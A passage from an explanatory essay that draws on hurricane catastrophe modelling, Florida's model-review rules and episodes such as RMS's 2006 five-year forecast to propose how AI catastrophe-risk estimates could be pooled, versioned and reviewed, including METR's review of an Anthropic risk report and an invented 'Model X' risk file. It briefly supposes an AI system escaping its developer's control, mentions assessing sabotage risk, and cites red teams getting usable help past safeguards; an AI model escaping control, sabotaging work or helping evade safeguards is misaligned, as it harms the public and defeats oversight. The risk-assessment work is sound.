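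These methods need questions whose answers can be checked. For AI catastrophe, one could weight forecasters by their accuracy on shorter-range questions, but this would probably leave the pooled estimate about where it was, because in the 2022 tournament that accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Wagers on human extinction don't help either, since nobody could collect the winnings.

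Insurers have somewhat better evidence. Mao recommends comparing models with past storms, recent science and the company's own claims, but warns that a company's history is too short to set the weights for the largest losses. According to Mao, the credit rating agency A.M. Best starts with a plain average when an insurer supplies results from several models. It accepts other weights if good evidence supports them, and expects the insurer's managers to explain their choice.

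Equal weights aren't always the cautious choice, because blending a good model with a poor one can make the result worse, as Latchman (2014) points out, writing for the vendor AIR. If one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, another's have a standard deviation of 3, and the errors are independent, an equal blend has a standard deviation of 1.58, which is worse than the first model alone. The best weights, 90 percent on the first model and 10 percent on the second, give 0.95, an improvement of only 5 percent over the first model. To choose those weights, the user has to know how much larger the second model's errors are.

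Calder and colleagues agree that a clearly better model should be used on its own. They want any insurer that does blend models to have independent evidence for the weights and approval from a committee with balanced membership. These requirements can prevent careless or self-serving choices, but a committee can't supply the missing evidence about rare events.

### Combining totals before combining steps

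Many AI risk estimates are calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Averaging forecasters' answers at each step before multiplying can produce a total that none of them believes. If two forecasters both reach 5 percent, one from steps of 50 and 10 percent and the other from steps of 10 and 50 percent, averaging first gives 30 percent for each step and a total of 9 percent.

Medians can do the opposite. Three forecasters might each see a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, but one expects it from biological weapons, one from cyberattacks and one from loss of control. If each considers the other two routes impossible, the median for every route is zero. The medians then add up to no risk at all, even though the forecasters, as in the river example, agree on the size of the risk and disagree only about where it lies.

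It is safer to calculate each forecaster's total and then combine the totals. The ransomware simulation by Murray and colleagues is similar in that each draw takes all its values from one expert. Calder and colleagues mention blending the components of catastrophe models as a possible future direction, but a modeler doing this would have to check that one model's winds are compatible with another's damage ratios.

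Different routes to a catastrophe can also share a step. Suppose two routes both require an AI system to escape its developer's control, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. After that, each route has an 80 percent chance of leading to disaster, so each has a total probability of 8 percent. Someone who treated the routes as independent would put the chance of at least one disaster at 15 percent. That can't be right, because neither can happen without the escape. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for two such routes:

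P(at least one) = first route + second route − (first route × second route ÷ shared step)

The answer is 9.6 percent if the two routes are independent once the system has escaped. With three or more routes, the totals and the overlaps between pairs aren't enough, so the modeler has to record which steps each route uses.

### What blending can't remove

The more independent the models are, the more an insurer gains by combining them. Guy Carpenter (2011), a reinsurance broker, notes that using several models reduces some errors but not the uncertainty from the historical data that all modelers share.

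Averaging six models would reduce the total error by 59 percent if their errors were independent, but by only 4 percent if the error they all share is typically three times as large as each model's own. An insurer that pays for six licenses may therefore get much less extra accuracy than it expects.

A partial remedy is to weight sources of evidence instead of people. Suppose three forecasters say 1 percent because they all rely on the same analysis, and a fourth says 10 percent after a separate investigation. The average of the four is 3.25 percent. Counting the first three as one source raises it to 5.5 percent. Forecasters' sources usually overlap only partly, so someone has to judge how much evidence each forecaster adds.

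### Outliers

The fund's formula gives the highest and lowest models the same small weight. This protects premiums from a mistake by one vendor, but it also lowers the total when the high estimates are further from the median than the low ones. This happens in the invented example, where the median of the six estimates is 3.5, the lowest is 2.5 below it and the highest is 8.5 above it.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are lopsided in the same way. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 3 percent, but a quarter of them said 12 percent or more. Even if everyone below the median had said zero, the arithmetic mean would have been at least 3.75 percent. Reporting the median is therefore also a choice of pooling rule, and it gives no extra weight to the most worried experts, however high their estimates.

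An outlier is worth checking for mistakes, since a forecaster may have misread the question or a modeler may have entered the wrong data. But being unusual is not in itself a reason to give a figure less weight. If the forecaster who said 10 percent has even a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall risk is at least 3.3 percent, whatever the others estimate.

An outlier might also have information that the others lack. A forecaster with access to an unreleased AI system could reasonably give a much higher or lower figure than people who have tested only public ones. It would be better to share that evidence and ask everyone to estimate again before combining the figures.

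### When to report the spread

Mao warns that blending can give a "false sense of security", because a single figure looks more certain than the estimates behind it. The danger is greatest when the decision depends on how the estimates are combined. Suppose a government would require a safety measure if the risk were above 2 percent. The arithmetic mean of the three AI forecasts is above that threshold, but the geometric mean of odds is not. Reporting only one of these means would hide the fact that the other leads to the opposite decision.

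*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) proposes a way to use several hurricane models without reducing them to one probability. Its "confidence approach" starts with a narrow set of estimates and adds wider sets. People can be more confident that a wider set contains the truth, but it is less precise. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so they should use a wider set.

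For example, an insurer might have five models that estimate the 200-year loss for the same properties at $60 billion, $70 billion, $75 billion, $80 billion and $140 billion. For a minor decision, it could use the middle three. To decide how much capital it needs to survive, it should probably include the $140 billion as well. Bradley's *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* applies this approach to prices and capital. A related draft, *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, uses a "cautiousness index" to set the width of an insurer's range.

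An AI developer could do the same. When deciding whether to run a cheap extra test, a central estimate of 1 percent may be enough. Before releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe, the developer should also ask whether the release would still be acceptable if the risk were 10 percent. Someone still has to judge how cautious to be and which estimates are credible enough to include. A very wide range of estimates may also justify almost any choice.

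If a decision does need a single figure, its publishers should also give the individual estimates and the rule used to combine them, so that others can try a different rule. The hurricane fund publishes its weights and two blended curves, but the vendors treat their individual results as confidential, so an insurer can't work out what a third set of weights would give. Forecasters of AI risk rarely have a commercial secret to protect, so they can publish every estimate, anonymously if necessary.

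## Controlling revisions and selective choice of models

A new version of a catastrophe model can raise an insurer's estimated losses by half, even when the insured houses haven't changed. The vendor may have added data, changed its method or corrected a mistake. An insurer that dislikes the new figure may be able to keep the old version, change a setting or use another vendor's model.

Choosing a model for its result distorts the estimate even if every model is sound. Suppose four models are each right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 percent. A user who always picks the lowest estimate will underestimate losses by about 21 percent on average, or 25 percent if there are six models. An insurer might want a high estimate when it asks a regulator for higher rates, and a low one when a rating agency checks its capital.

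### The five-year forecast of 2006

Hurricane modelers used to assume that storms would be about as frequent as they had been since 1900. After the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a vendor now owned by Moody's, switched to a forecast for the next five years. In October 2005, it brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda and asked them how many storms to expect.

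Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, report that the company averaged the answers and got 2.1 US hurricane landfalls a year, compared with 1.7 since 1900. For major hurricanes (Category 3 or stronger), the average was 0.9, about 35 percent above the long-term rate.

As a check, RMS multiplied the 3.9 major hurricanes a year it expected in the whole Atlantic by 27 percent, the share that had reached the US coast at that strength since 1950. The result was about 1 a year, close to the experts' figure. But from 1995 to 2003 the share had been only about 10 percent, which would give 0.4 a year, well below the long-term rate. The check therefore depended on the share returning to normal, which Lonfat and colleagues reasonably expected.

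RMS said the new rates would raise average yearly losses by 40 percent in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). The increase was closer to 50 percent compared with the older average, which left out 2004 and 2005. Since 1.5 divided by 1.4 is 1.07, adding those two seasons raised losses by only about 7 percent, and the change of method accounted for the rest.

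For losses with return periods of 50 to 100 years, the increase was only 15 to 25 percent. This is consistent with the larger figures. If every storm becomes 35 percent more frequent, the average annual loss rises by 35 percent, but the new 100-year loss is only the old 135-year loss.

For the newspaper investigation *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, St. John (2010) interviewed some of the scientists. Jim Elsner said, "We were just winging it." Kerry Emanuel had come to doubt all five-year predictions of major hurricanes, while Tom Knutson stood by his answers. RMS hadn't told the experts how their hurricane rates would translate into losses. Withholding this information can stop experts from tailoring their answers to a financial result, but Elsner became uneasy when he realized that the numbers would go into a program for setting prices.

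A second panel in October 2006 produced estimates within 1 or 2 percent of the first panel's on most measures. Three of the second panel's seven members had also been on the first, so this agreement was weaker support than it seems. AIR, a rival vendor, produced its own five-year model in 2006, using an approach that Emanuel and Elsner had reviewed, according to *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models* (Clark 2009).

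Insurers acted before the model was finished. St. John reports that State Farm added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses and therefore bought more reinsurance, which led to a 47 percent rate increase in Florida. Allstate raised the losses from its long-term model by 41 percent. The rating agency A.M. Best began using the five-year rates in its test of insurers' finances, and the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. Hurricane Katrina would have made insurance more expensive anyway, so the model caused only part of the increase in premiums.

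### Florida's refusal and the forecast's record

In 2007, RMS submitted the five-year version for review in Florida. The Professional Team questioned how the company had chosen its scientists and what it had asked them, and couldn't verify that the elicitation was an acceptable technique. RMS withdrew the model rather than ask for a second inspection, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). The Commission then accepted a version that used the average since 1900, as PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Hurricane Model Re-Certified* (2007) reports.

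RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. But the reviewers had objected to how RMS produced its figure, and a Commission member said the Commission had no absolute rule against five-year models.

The forecast implied 10 or 11 US landfalls from 2006 to 2010, but there were four, none of them in Florida. If storms strike independently, four or fewer landfalls should happen in only about 2 percent of five-year periods at the forecast rate and 7 percent at the long-term rate, so both rates fit the result poorly. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should then have given the long-term rate a probability of about 76 percent.

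Losses were also far below the forecast. Karen Clark calculated that RMS's figures implied $54.6 billion of insured losses from 2006 to 2009, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The actual total was $13.3 billion, while the long-term average implied $40 billion.

David Smith of the vendor EQECAT replied that the result depends on the starting year. According to figures quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011), losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, and the models had predicted $12 billion to $13 billion. However, modelers had decided they needed a new forecast partly because of the 2004 and 2005 storms, so counting those years as evidence for the forecast would test it on data they had already seen.

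In 2008, RMS asked another panel to rank 39 statistical models, giving each expert 30 tiddlywinks to distribute among them. One member, Roger Pielke, later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. This suggests that the outcome depended mostly on which models RMS had listed and very little on the experts.

That panel's choices lowered the estimated rate of major hurricanes by 11 percent, from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. St. John writes that the risk fell by a third, which is true only of the excess over the historical rate of 0.63. Many underwriters who had quickly adopted the increase ignored the reduction, according to a broker whom St. John quotes. If successive versions of a model give losses of 10, 14, 12 and 9, a user who accepts only increases will stay at 14, although the four average 11.25.

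By 2017, RMS had replaced the panels with 13 statistical models, weighted by how well each would have predicted the past. RMS (2017) announced that its forecast of US landfalls was 1 percent below the long-term average, the first time it had been below average. The average annual loss was 16 percent lower than under the previous forecast. The hurricane season a few months later was one of the costliest on record.

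RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) explains why the company kept the forecast and how the 2018 season would affect the next one. A quiet season would leave the next forecast below average, while a single major hurricane landfall in the United States would push it slightly above. NOAA's *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* (2024) records that Michael struck Florida as a Category 5 hurricane in October 2018. RMS's clients therefore knew which way the next forecast should move before the company released it, and they could see that one storm was enough to move it from below average to above.

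### The 2011 update

On February 28, 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, with stronger inland winds, more vulnerable buildings and higher losses from storm surge. Insurers' modeled losses rose by 20 to 100 percent, and sometimes more, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). In Louisiana, the average annual loss from wind rose by 50 percent, according to the minutes of a state insurance commission (LPCIC, 2011).

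"Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed," complained Michael Kerner, an executive at the insurer Zurich. The property he insured hadn't changed, but the old estimate may have been too low all along. RMS cited new information from the preceding years. A revision this large means at least one of the two versions was badly wrong, but it doesn't show which.

The update also affected catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. S&P, a rating agency, put 17 of them on watch for a downgrade, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011). Nakada, an RMS executive, writes in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) that S&P eventually downgraded 11. Nakada adds that S&P reviewed only bonds that RMS had modeled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings because their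 sellers had used different vendors.

Investors reacted more calmly. Before the update, a typical bond paid the interest on safe investments plus 5 percent a year and twice the bond's modeled expected loss, so a bond with an expected loss of 1 percent paid 7 percent above the safe rate. When the new model doubled the expected loss to 2 percent, the old formula would have required 9 percent, but bonds kept selling at about 7 percent. Nakada infers that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk but used something else, perhaps intuition, to set the overall price.

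Some sellers of catastrophe bonds apparently avoided RMS's new model. When RMS released the update, it had modeled nearly a third of the outstanding US hurricane bonds. In the rest of 2011 it modeled only one new catastrophe bond, which covered earthquakes, while AIR modeled 16 transactions and EQECAT modeled three, according to Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011*. This doesn't prove that sellers were shopping for low estimates, because some of RMS's clients issued no bonds that season, and others may have distrusted such a large change.

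Insurers were slow to adopt the update too. About 80 percent of US primary insurers used RMS, but fewer than a quarter of those had applied the changes by August, according to an estimate in PropertyCasualty360's *Bermuda Players See Big Potential Upside of Massive Cat Losses* (2011). Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) describes insurers that went back to long-term hurricane rates, rejected the default storm surge assumptions or began blending several models. Each of these choices can be scientifically sound, but an outsider can't tell whether an insurer chose for scientific reasons or for convenience unless it wrote down its reasons before seeing the new total.

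Changing vendors did not guarantee stability. AIR's June 2010 update changed the modeled average annual losses of Guy Carpenter's clients by between −21 and +62 percent, although AIR's chief executive later said that a robust model "should not require dramatic updates".

### Florida's rules on changes

Florida law prevents some of this. Under the Florida Statutes, an insurer "may not modify or adjust" an accepted model in a rate filing, so it could not add 41 percent to the model's losses, as Allstate did. But the law doesn't cover the models that reinsurers use, so a forecast that Florida refused to accept could still affect homeowners' premiums through the price of reinsurance.

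A vendor that submits a new version of its model must report the percentage change in losses from the accepted version. If it revises a submission because of an error, it must explain when and how it found the error, why the error occurred and how it will avoid similar ones.

Sometimes a vendor discovers after the vote that the model its clients use differs from the one that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepted. It must report this without delay, and the consequences depend on the size of the difference:

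| Type | Effect on estimated losses | Time to correct the model | Status of the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | No correction required | Continues if the vendor documents the difference |
| II | At most 1% in any ZIP Code, and too small to alter the first three digits of a probable maximum loss | 14 days | Suspended if the vendor misses the deadline |
| III | Anything larger | 60 days | Suspended immediately, and withdrawn if the vendor misses the deadline |

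These limits are much tighter than the differences Florida tolerates between versions. The Commission accepted a new Impact Forecasting model that raised the estimate of Florida's average annual loss by 20 percent, but an unreported difference of 1.1 percent in a single ZIP Code would suspend the same model. The rule makes sense because it is meant to ensure that insurers use the model the reviewers examined, whether or not that model is accurate.

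Vendors can make minor updates between reviews. If an update doesn't affect Florida's losses, a senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist certify this, and the Commission's chair consults members of the Professional Team. An update to ZIP Code locations may change losses, but the vendor has to list every point that moved by a mile or more and show that the changes in losses follow logically.

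Updates to the software on which a model runs are the quickest to approve, and insurers can use them for up to 60 days while awaiting approval. Letters from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) show that it approved ten such updates from Moody's between June 2025 and May 2026, each within 5 to 21 days. None changed the hurricane model itself.

### What an insurer may still choose

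The law expressly allows insurers to use a straight average of several models for residential flood insurance, but gives no such permission for hurricane insurance. This suggests that averaging hurricane models would count as adjusting them, although this isn't explicit in the 2024 text of the statute. The state's hurricane fund, which blends all the accepted models, comes under a separate, looser provision.

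The same section of the law does not prohibit switching models. An insurer that may not change a model's result by even 1 percent can apparently replace the model with another accepted one whose result is 20 percent higher. The insurer must still justify its rates to the insurance regulator, which can compare them with the public model.

Acceptances expire, which limits how long an insurer can keep using an old version of a model. The current acceptances end on November 1, 2027, and insurers may use those models in filings for another 120 days, until the end of February 2028. The Commission plans to vote on the next versions between May and July 2027, so for several months an insurer may be able to choose between a vendor's old and new models. To prevent this, a regulator could require an insurer that switches to show what its rates would have been under the old model.

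### A change log for AI estimates

An AI risk estimate needs a version number, just as a hurricane model does. The number should identify the AI system and its safeguards, the wording of the question, the evidence available, the experts consulted and the method of combining their answers, so that readers can see which of these changed between versions.

A change log should separate new evidence from new method. To do this, researchers can run the old method on the new evidence and the new method on the old evidence. These are invented estimates of the yearly risk of some catastrophe:

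| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| New method | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The published estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.15 percent entirely because the method changed. Under either method, the new evidence raised the estimated risk by half. The new method may well be better, but readers should know that the test results were worrying. If the effect of the evidence depends on the method, the log should report the comparison under each one.

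Florida's 1 percent limit would be meaningless for an AI estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10. A better rule would classify an error by whether it changes the estimate by more than, say, a factor of 2, or moves it across a threshold that matters for a decision. Even a small error should count as severe if it moves the estimate across such a threshold.

### Committing before the results are known

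RMS's scenarios for the 2018 season are a useful precedent for AI developers. Before a developer tests a new system, its forecasters could state how each possible result would change their risk estimate. Suppose they put the risk at 1 percent, and say they would raise it to 3 percent if the system can complete a certain dangerous task and lower it to 0.7 percent if it can't. These estimates are consistent only if the forecasters see about a 13 percent chance that the system will succeed, because the average of the two later figures, weighted by their probabilities, must equal 1 percent. If they consider success as likely as failure, their present estimate should be 1.85 percent.

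Registration also makes it harder to hide unwelcome estimates. A developer might commission four independent groups and publish only the lowest figure. If each group's estimate is typically off by a factor of 3, the published one will understate the risk by a factor of about 3 on average. Registering each study when the developer commissions it would let outsiders notice that three studies are missing. The register should also state the rule for combining the estimates.

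A developer can also change its own risk thresholds. For example, it might promise not to release any system with a yearly catastrophe risk above 0.1 percent, estimate the risk of its next system at 0.3 percent, and then raise the threshold to 0.5 percent. The estimate could be honest, but a system that would have failed now passes. There may be good reasons to correct a badly chosen threshold, but the developer should announce the change before it knows the test results, explain it, and report whether the system would have passed under the old threshold.

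### Checks that can keep up with AI releases

Florida revises its hurricane standards every two years, and an acceptance under the 2025 standards will expire four years after their publication. Frontier AI developers release new systems months apart. A developer that released a new system every four months would release twelve in four years, so an acceptance that lasted that long would mostly cover systems nobody used anymore.

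Some of Florida's checks are much faster than its full review, and they suggest what reviewers could do for each release:

| Time available | What Florida does in that time | What AI reviewers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three weeks | Approves software updates | Confirm the version and safeguards, rerun the old method, check the forecasts for consistency, publish any change of threshold |
| Two weeks to two months | Has vendors correct errors | Audit the change log, repeat a fixed set of tests, ask a standing panel about the steps that changed |
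| A year or more | Revises standards and reviews whole models | Examine the method itself, replace the panel, run large studies of people with and without AI |

The fast checks need preparation. A panel can respond within weeks only if its members have already agreed to serve and can see confidential results. Reviewers can rerun a calculation only if the developer has kept the old code and data.

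The quickest procedure suits only updates that leave the risk unchanged. Moody's could show that its model estimated the same hurricane losses on the new software, but developers usually release a new AI system because it has new abilities. Most releases would therefore need at least the second row of checks.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the estimated risk by 20 percent, no single update looks alarming, but together they multiply the estimate by more than six. Florida avoids this problem in its letters to Moody's by comparing every software update with the same original version, RiskLink 25.0, and often also with a more recent one. AI reviewers could likewise compare each new system with the last fully reviewed one, and start another full review once the estimate has doubled.

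## Building a review process for AI risk estimates

Hurricane modelers submit to Florida's review because insurers there can't set prices with a model that hasn't passed. AI developers have had no such incentive, but that is starting to change. By December 2026, the European Union and at least three American states had adopted rules on catastrophic risks from AI, though none of the rules appears to require a numerical probability.

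### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the code lets them give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely", instead of numbers.

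*Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must also submit a report on each model before they release it. In the report, the developer must justify accepting the risk and state what would undermine that justification. Developers must usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a version number and a change log. However, each developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do. The code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify how large. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026.

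According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while state bodies may check what they say. The report adds that New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. A developer that rates its risk as "low" would probably satisfy all three states. Legislators increasingly base reporting duties on safety frameworks that the companies wrote, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so a vague framework leads to vague reports.

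In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for stricter federal legislation, starting with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would have to assess the risk every time they began training a new frontier model or put one to use internally. The government could block any training or release that posed an "unacceptable risk". Stanton mentions no probability, so it is unclear how anyone would decide what is unacceptable.

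Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In insurance terms, the threshold specifies the size of the loss but not the return period. Almost any widely used AI system could conceivably contribute to a $1 billion loss, so a regulator would also need to know whether "threatened" means one chance in ten or one in a million.

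### METR's review of an Anthropic report

Outside reviewers have already examined some developers' risk reports without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reviewed that part of the report.

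Anthropic's own tests had mostly become too easy for its models, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic shared privately, including the survey questions, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. A small METR team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

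METR objected mainly that the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance". The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40 percent or at 1 percent. The survey's title and wording might also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic contacted only the five employees who did not choose the lowest answer at first, asked them to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

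METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. Even if AI couldn't replace researchers entirely, it might run all their experiments and greatly speed up progress while people chose the direction. Anthropic had assumed, without giving reasons, that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months people had spent using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It judged that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR could express this because it graded the reasoning, the information and its agreement with each claim separately, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

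The review led to only small corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it wrote a second version of the review without those two objections. Its overall judgment stayed the same. METR worked on the review from March 6 to April 27 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

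During this trial of the process, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not use that right and made no redactions. METR was free to say that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto, but they would not have learned what METR had found. METR wants future developers to have only the right to make redactions, as is already the case for hurricane model vendors under Florida's rules.

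Reviewers can also judge whether a developer's redactions are fair, so that readers who can't see the redacted passages at least learn whether an outsider thinks the secrecy is justified. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of an earlier report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR (2026) considered, among other things, whether the redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency.

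But a voluntary review may not happen again. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the next risk report, from August 2026, but had not done so.

### Who should review the estimates

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commission | The law can let it demand evidence and block a release | Slow, and its seats may stay vacant | Setting the questions, choosing inspectors, making the decision |
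| Accredited private evaluators | Technical skill and speed | Often depend on the developer for access or payment | Inspecting tests, safeguards and calculations |
| Insurers and bond investors | Lose money if an estimate is too low | Cover only part of the loss and have little experience of AI | Checking estimates of losses they insure |

Of the three, only insurers automatically pay for a mistake. But insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company may take less care if somebody else will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. In the past cases Trout reviews, some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to hide information.

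Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers may stop buying a faulty product, but bystanders don't have that leverage, and a company that can't afford to compensate them has less reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and its system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer would expect to pay only $50 million of it.

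Insurance prices would have a similar limitation. An insurer that covered the first $5 billion of damage would expect to pay $5 million a year, and this figure would stay the same if the damage were $10 trillion. Its price could therefore reflect its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, but not of the size of the worst ones.

Trout recommends legally requiring developers to buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Because the members of a mutual would help pay for each other's accidents, they would have a reason to watch each other closely. However, they would all benefit from low premiums, so they might accept a risk estimate that was too low for the whole industry. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,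 which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although it did not fund the article.

Ordinary insurers don't seem ready to review AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

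Past claims won't help much either. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy and 512-fold before a three-year catastrophe bond matured. They suggest basing prices partly on tests of the systems. This is sensible, but an insurer that relies on the same tests as the other reviewers doesn't give an independent opinion.

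Trout and colleagues think that if insurers cooperate, they could offer cover in the billions of dollars by 2030. For the most extreme losses, they suggest a mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds. However, a bond's price would be a poor measure of a small probability. Under the pricing formula typical before 2011, a bond with a 0.1 percent expected loss would pay 5.2 percent above the safe rate, and one with a 0.5 percent expected loss would pay 6 percent. The second bond's expected loss is five times as large, but an ordinary change in the market could easily hide the difference of 0.8 percentage points in what the bonds pay.

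The best arrangement probably combines all three. A commission would choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on developers, and make the final decision. Insurers' prices would be a useful warning if they differed sharply from the accepted estimate.

### A specimen file

This file is for an invented system, Model X, and all its figures are invented. The regulator's limit for the event is a yearly probability of 0.2 percent.

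| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that, during 2027, attackers with usable help from Model X version 3 will cut off power to at least one million American customers for at least a day? |
| Loss measure | Economic damage in dollars, with deaths counted separately |
| Developer's estimate | 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.008% to 1.2% |
| Main sensitivities | Whether intruders can cause a long blackout, and whether the safeguards are running |
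| Rival estimates | Public model: 0.03%. Panel of forecasters: 0.6% |
| Reviewers' finding | The evidence supports a release to vetted customers but not a general release |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or earlier if a new version appears, the safeguards fail, the estimate doubles or a similar attack happens |

The developer multiplied four numbers:

| Step | Estimate | Plausible range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
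| Capable groups that try in a year | 5 | 2.5–10 | Records of past intrusions |
| Chance that a group gets usable help despite the safeguards | 10% | 3.3–30% | Three of 30 outside test teams succeeded |
| Chance that it then takes control of a utility's equipment | 4% | 1–16% | Trials on a copy of a utility's network |
| Chance that it then causes a blackout of this size | 5% | 1–25% | Engineers' judgment |

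The result is 5 × 10% × 4% × 5%, or 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about 12, which gives the range in the file. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is 120.

**Extra risk.** Some of these attacks would succeed without Model X. In the trials, teams took control 4 percent of the time with its help and 1 percent of the time without it. A quarter of the 0.1 percent risk would therefore exist anyway, and Model X adds the remaining 0.075 percentage points.

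**Losses.** Engineers expect a fifth of such blackouts to cost $500 million, three fifths to cost $4 billion and a fifth to cost $30 billion. The average is $8.5 billion, so the expected loss is $8.5 million a year. The $30 billion blackouts account for about 70 percent of that expected loss. The yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.02 percent, or once in 5,000 years.

**Sensitivities.** The last step has the weakest evidence and accounts for 42 percent of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Knowing it exactly would reduce the overall uncertainty factor from 12 to about 7, while knowing the exact number of hostile groups would reduce it only to 11. The estimate also assumes that the safeguards work as tested. With the safeguards off, every group could get help and the risk would be 1 percent. A 5 percent chance that they were off without anyone noticing would raise the estimate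 from 0.1 to 0.145 percent.

The developer first submitted an estimate of 0.02 percent, because its staff had obtained usable help in only 2 percent of one-day tests. The reviewers objected that real attackers could spend weeks trying but, like Florida's inspectors, didn't suggest a correction. The developer paid outside teams to run longer tests and raised the 2 percent figure to 10 percent.

**Rival estimates.** The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, so the file has to explain the gap. The public model uses 1.5 hostile groups a year where the developer's uses 5, which accounts for the whole difference between their estimates. The forecasters also considered attackers who steal the AI model and run it without safeguards, which the four steps don't cover. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 0.24 percent, which is above the regulator's limit, but the geometric mean of their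 odds is 0.12 percent, which is below it.

The reviewers find that the developer's estimate is within the limit, but much of its range is above it. If vetting customers cut the chance of usable help from 10 to 1 percent, even the top of the range would fall to 0.12 percent, so the reviewers accept only the restricted release. They would also ask the developer to add theft of the model to the estimate before the next review.

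The estimate covers a year, but the finding is valid for only about six months. If the tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length every four months, they will be 2.8 times as long in six months, and attackers may by then be combining Model X with newer tools.

### The developer creates the risk

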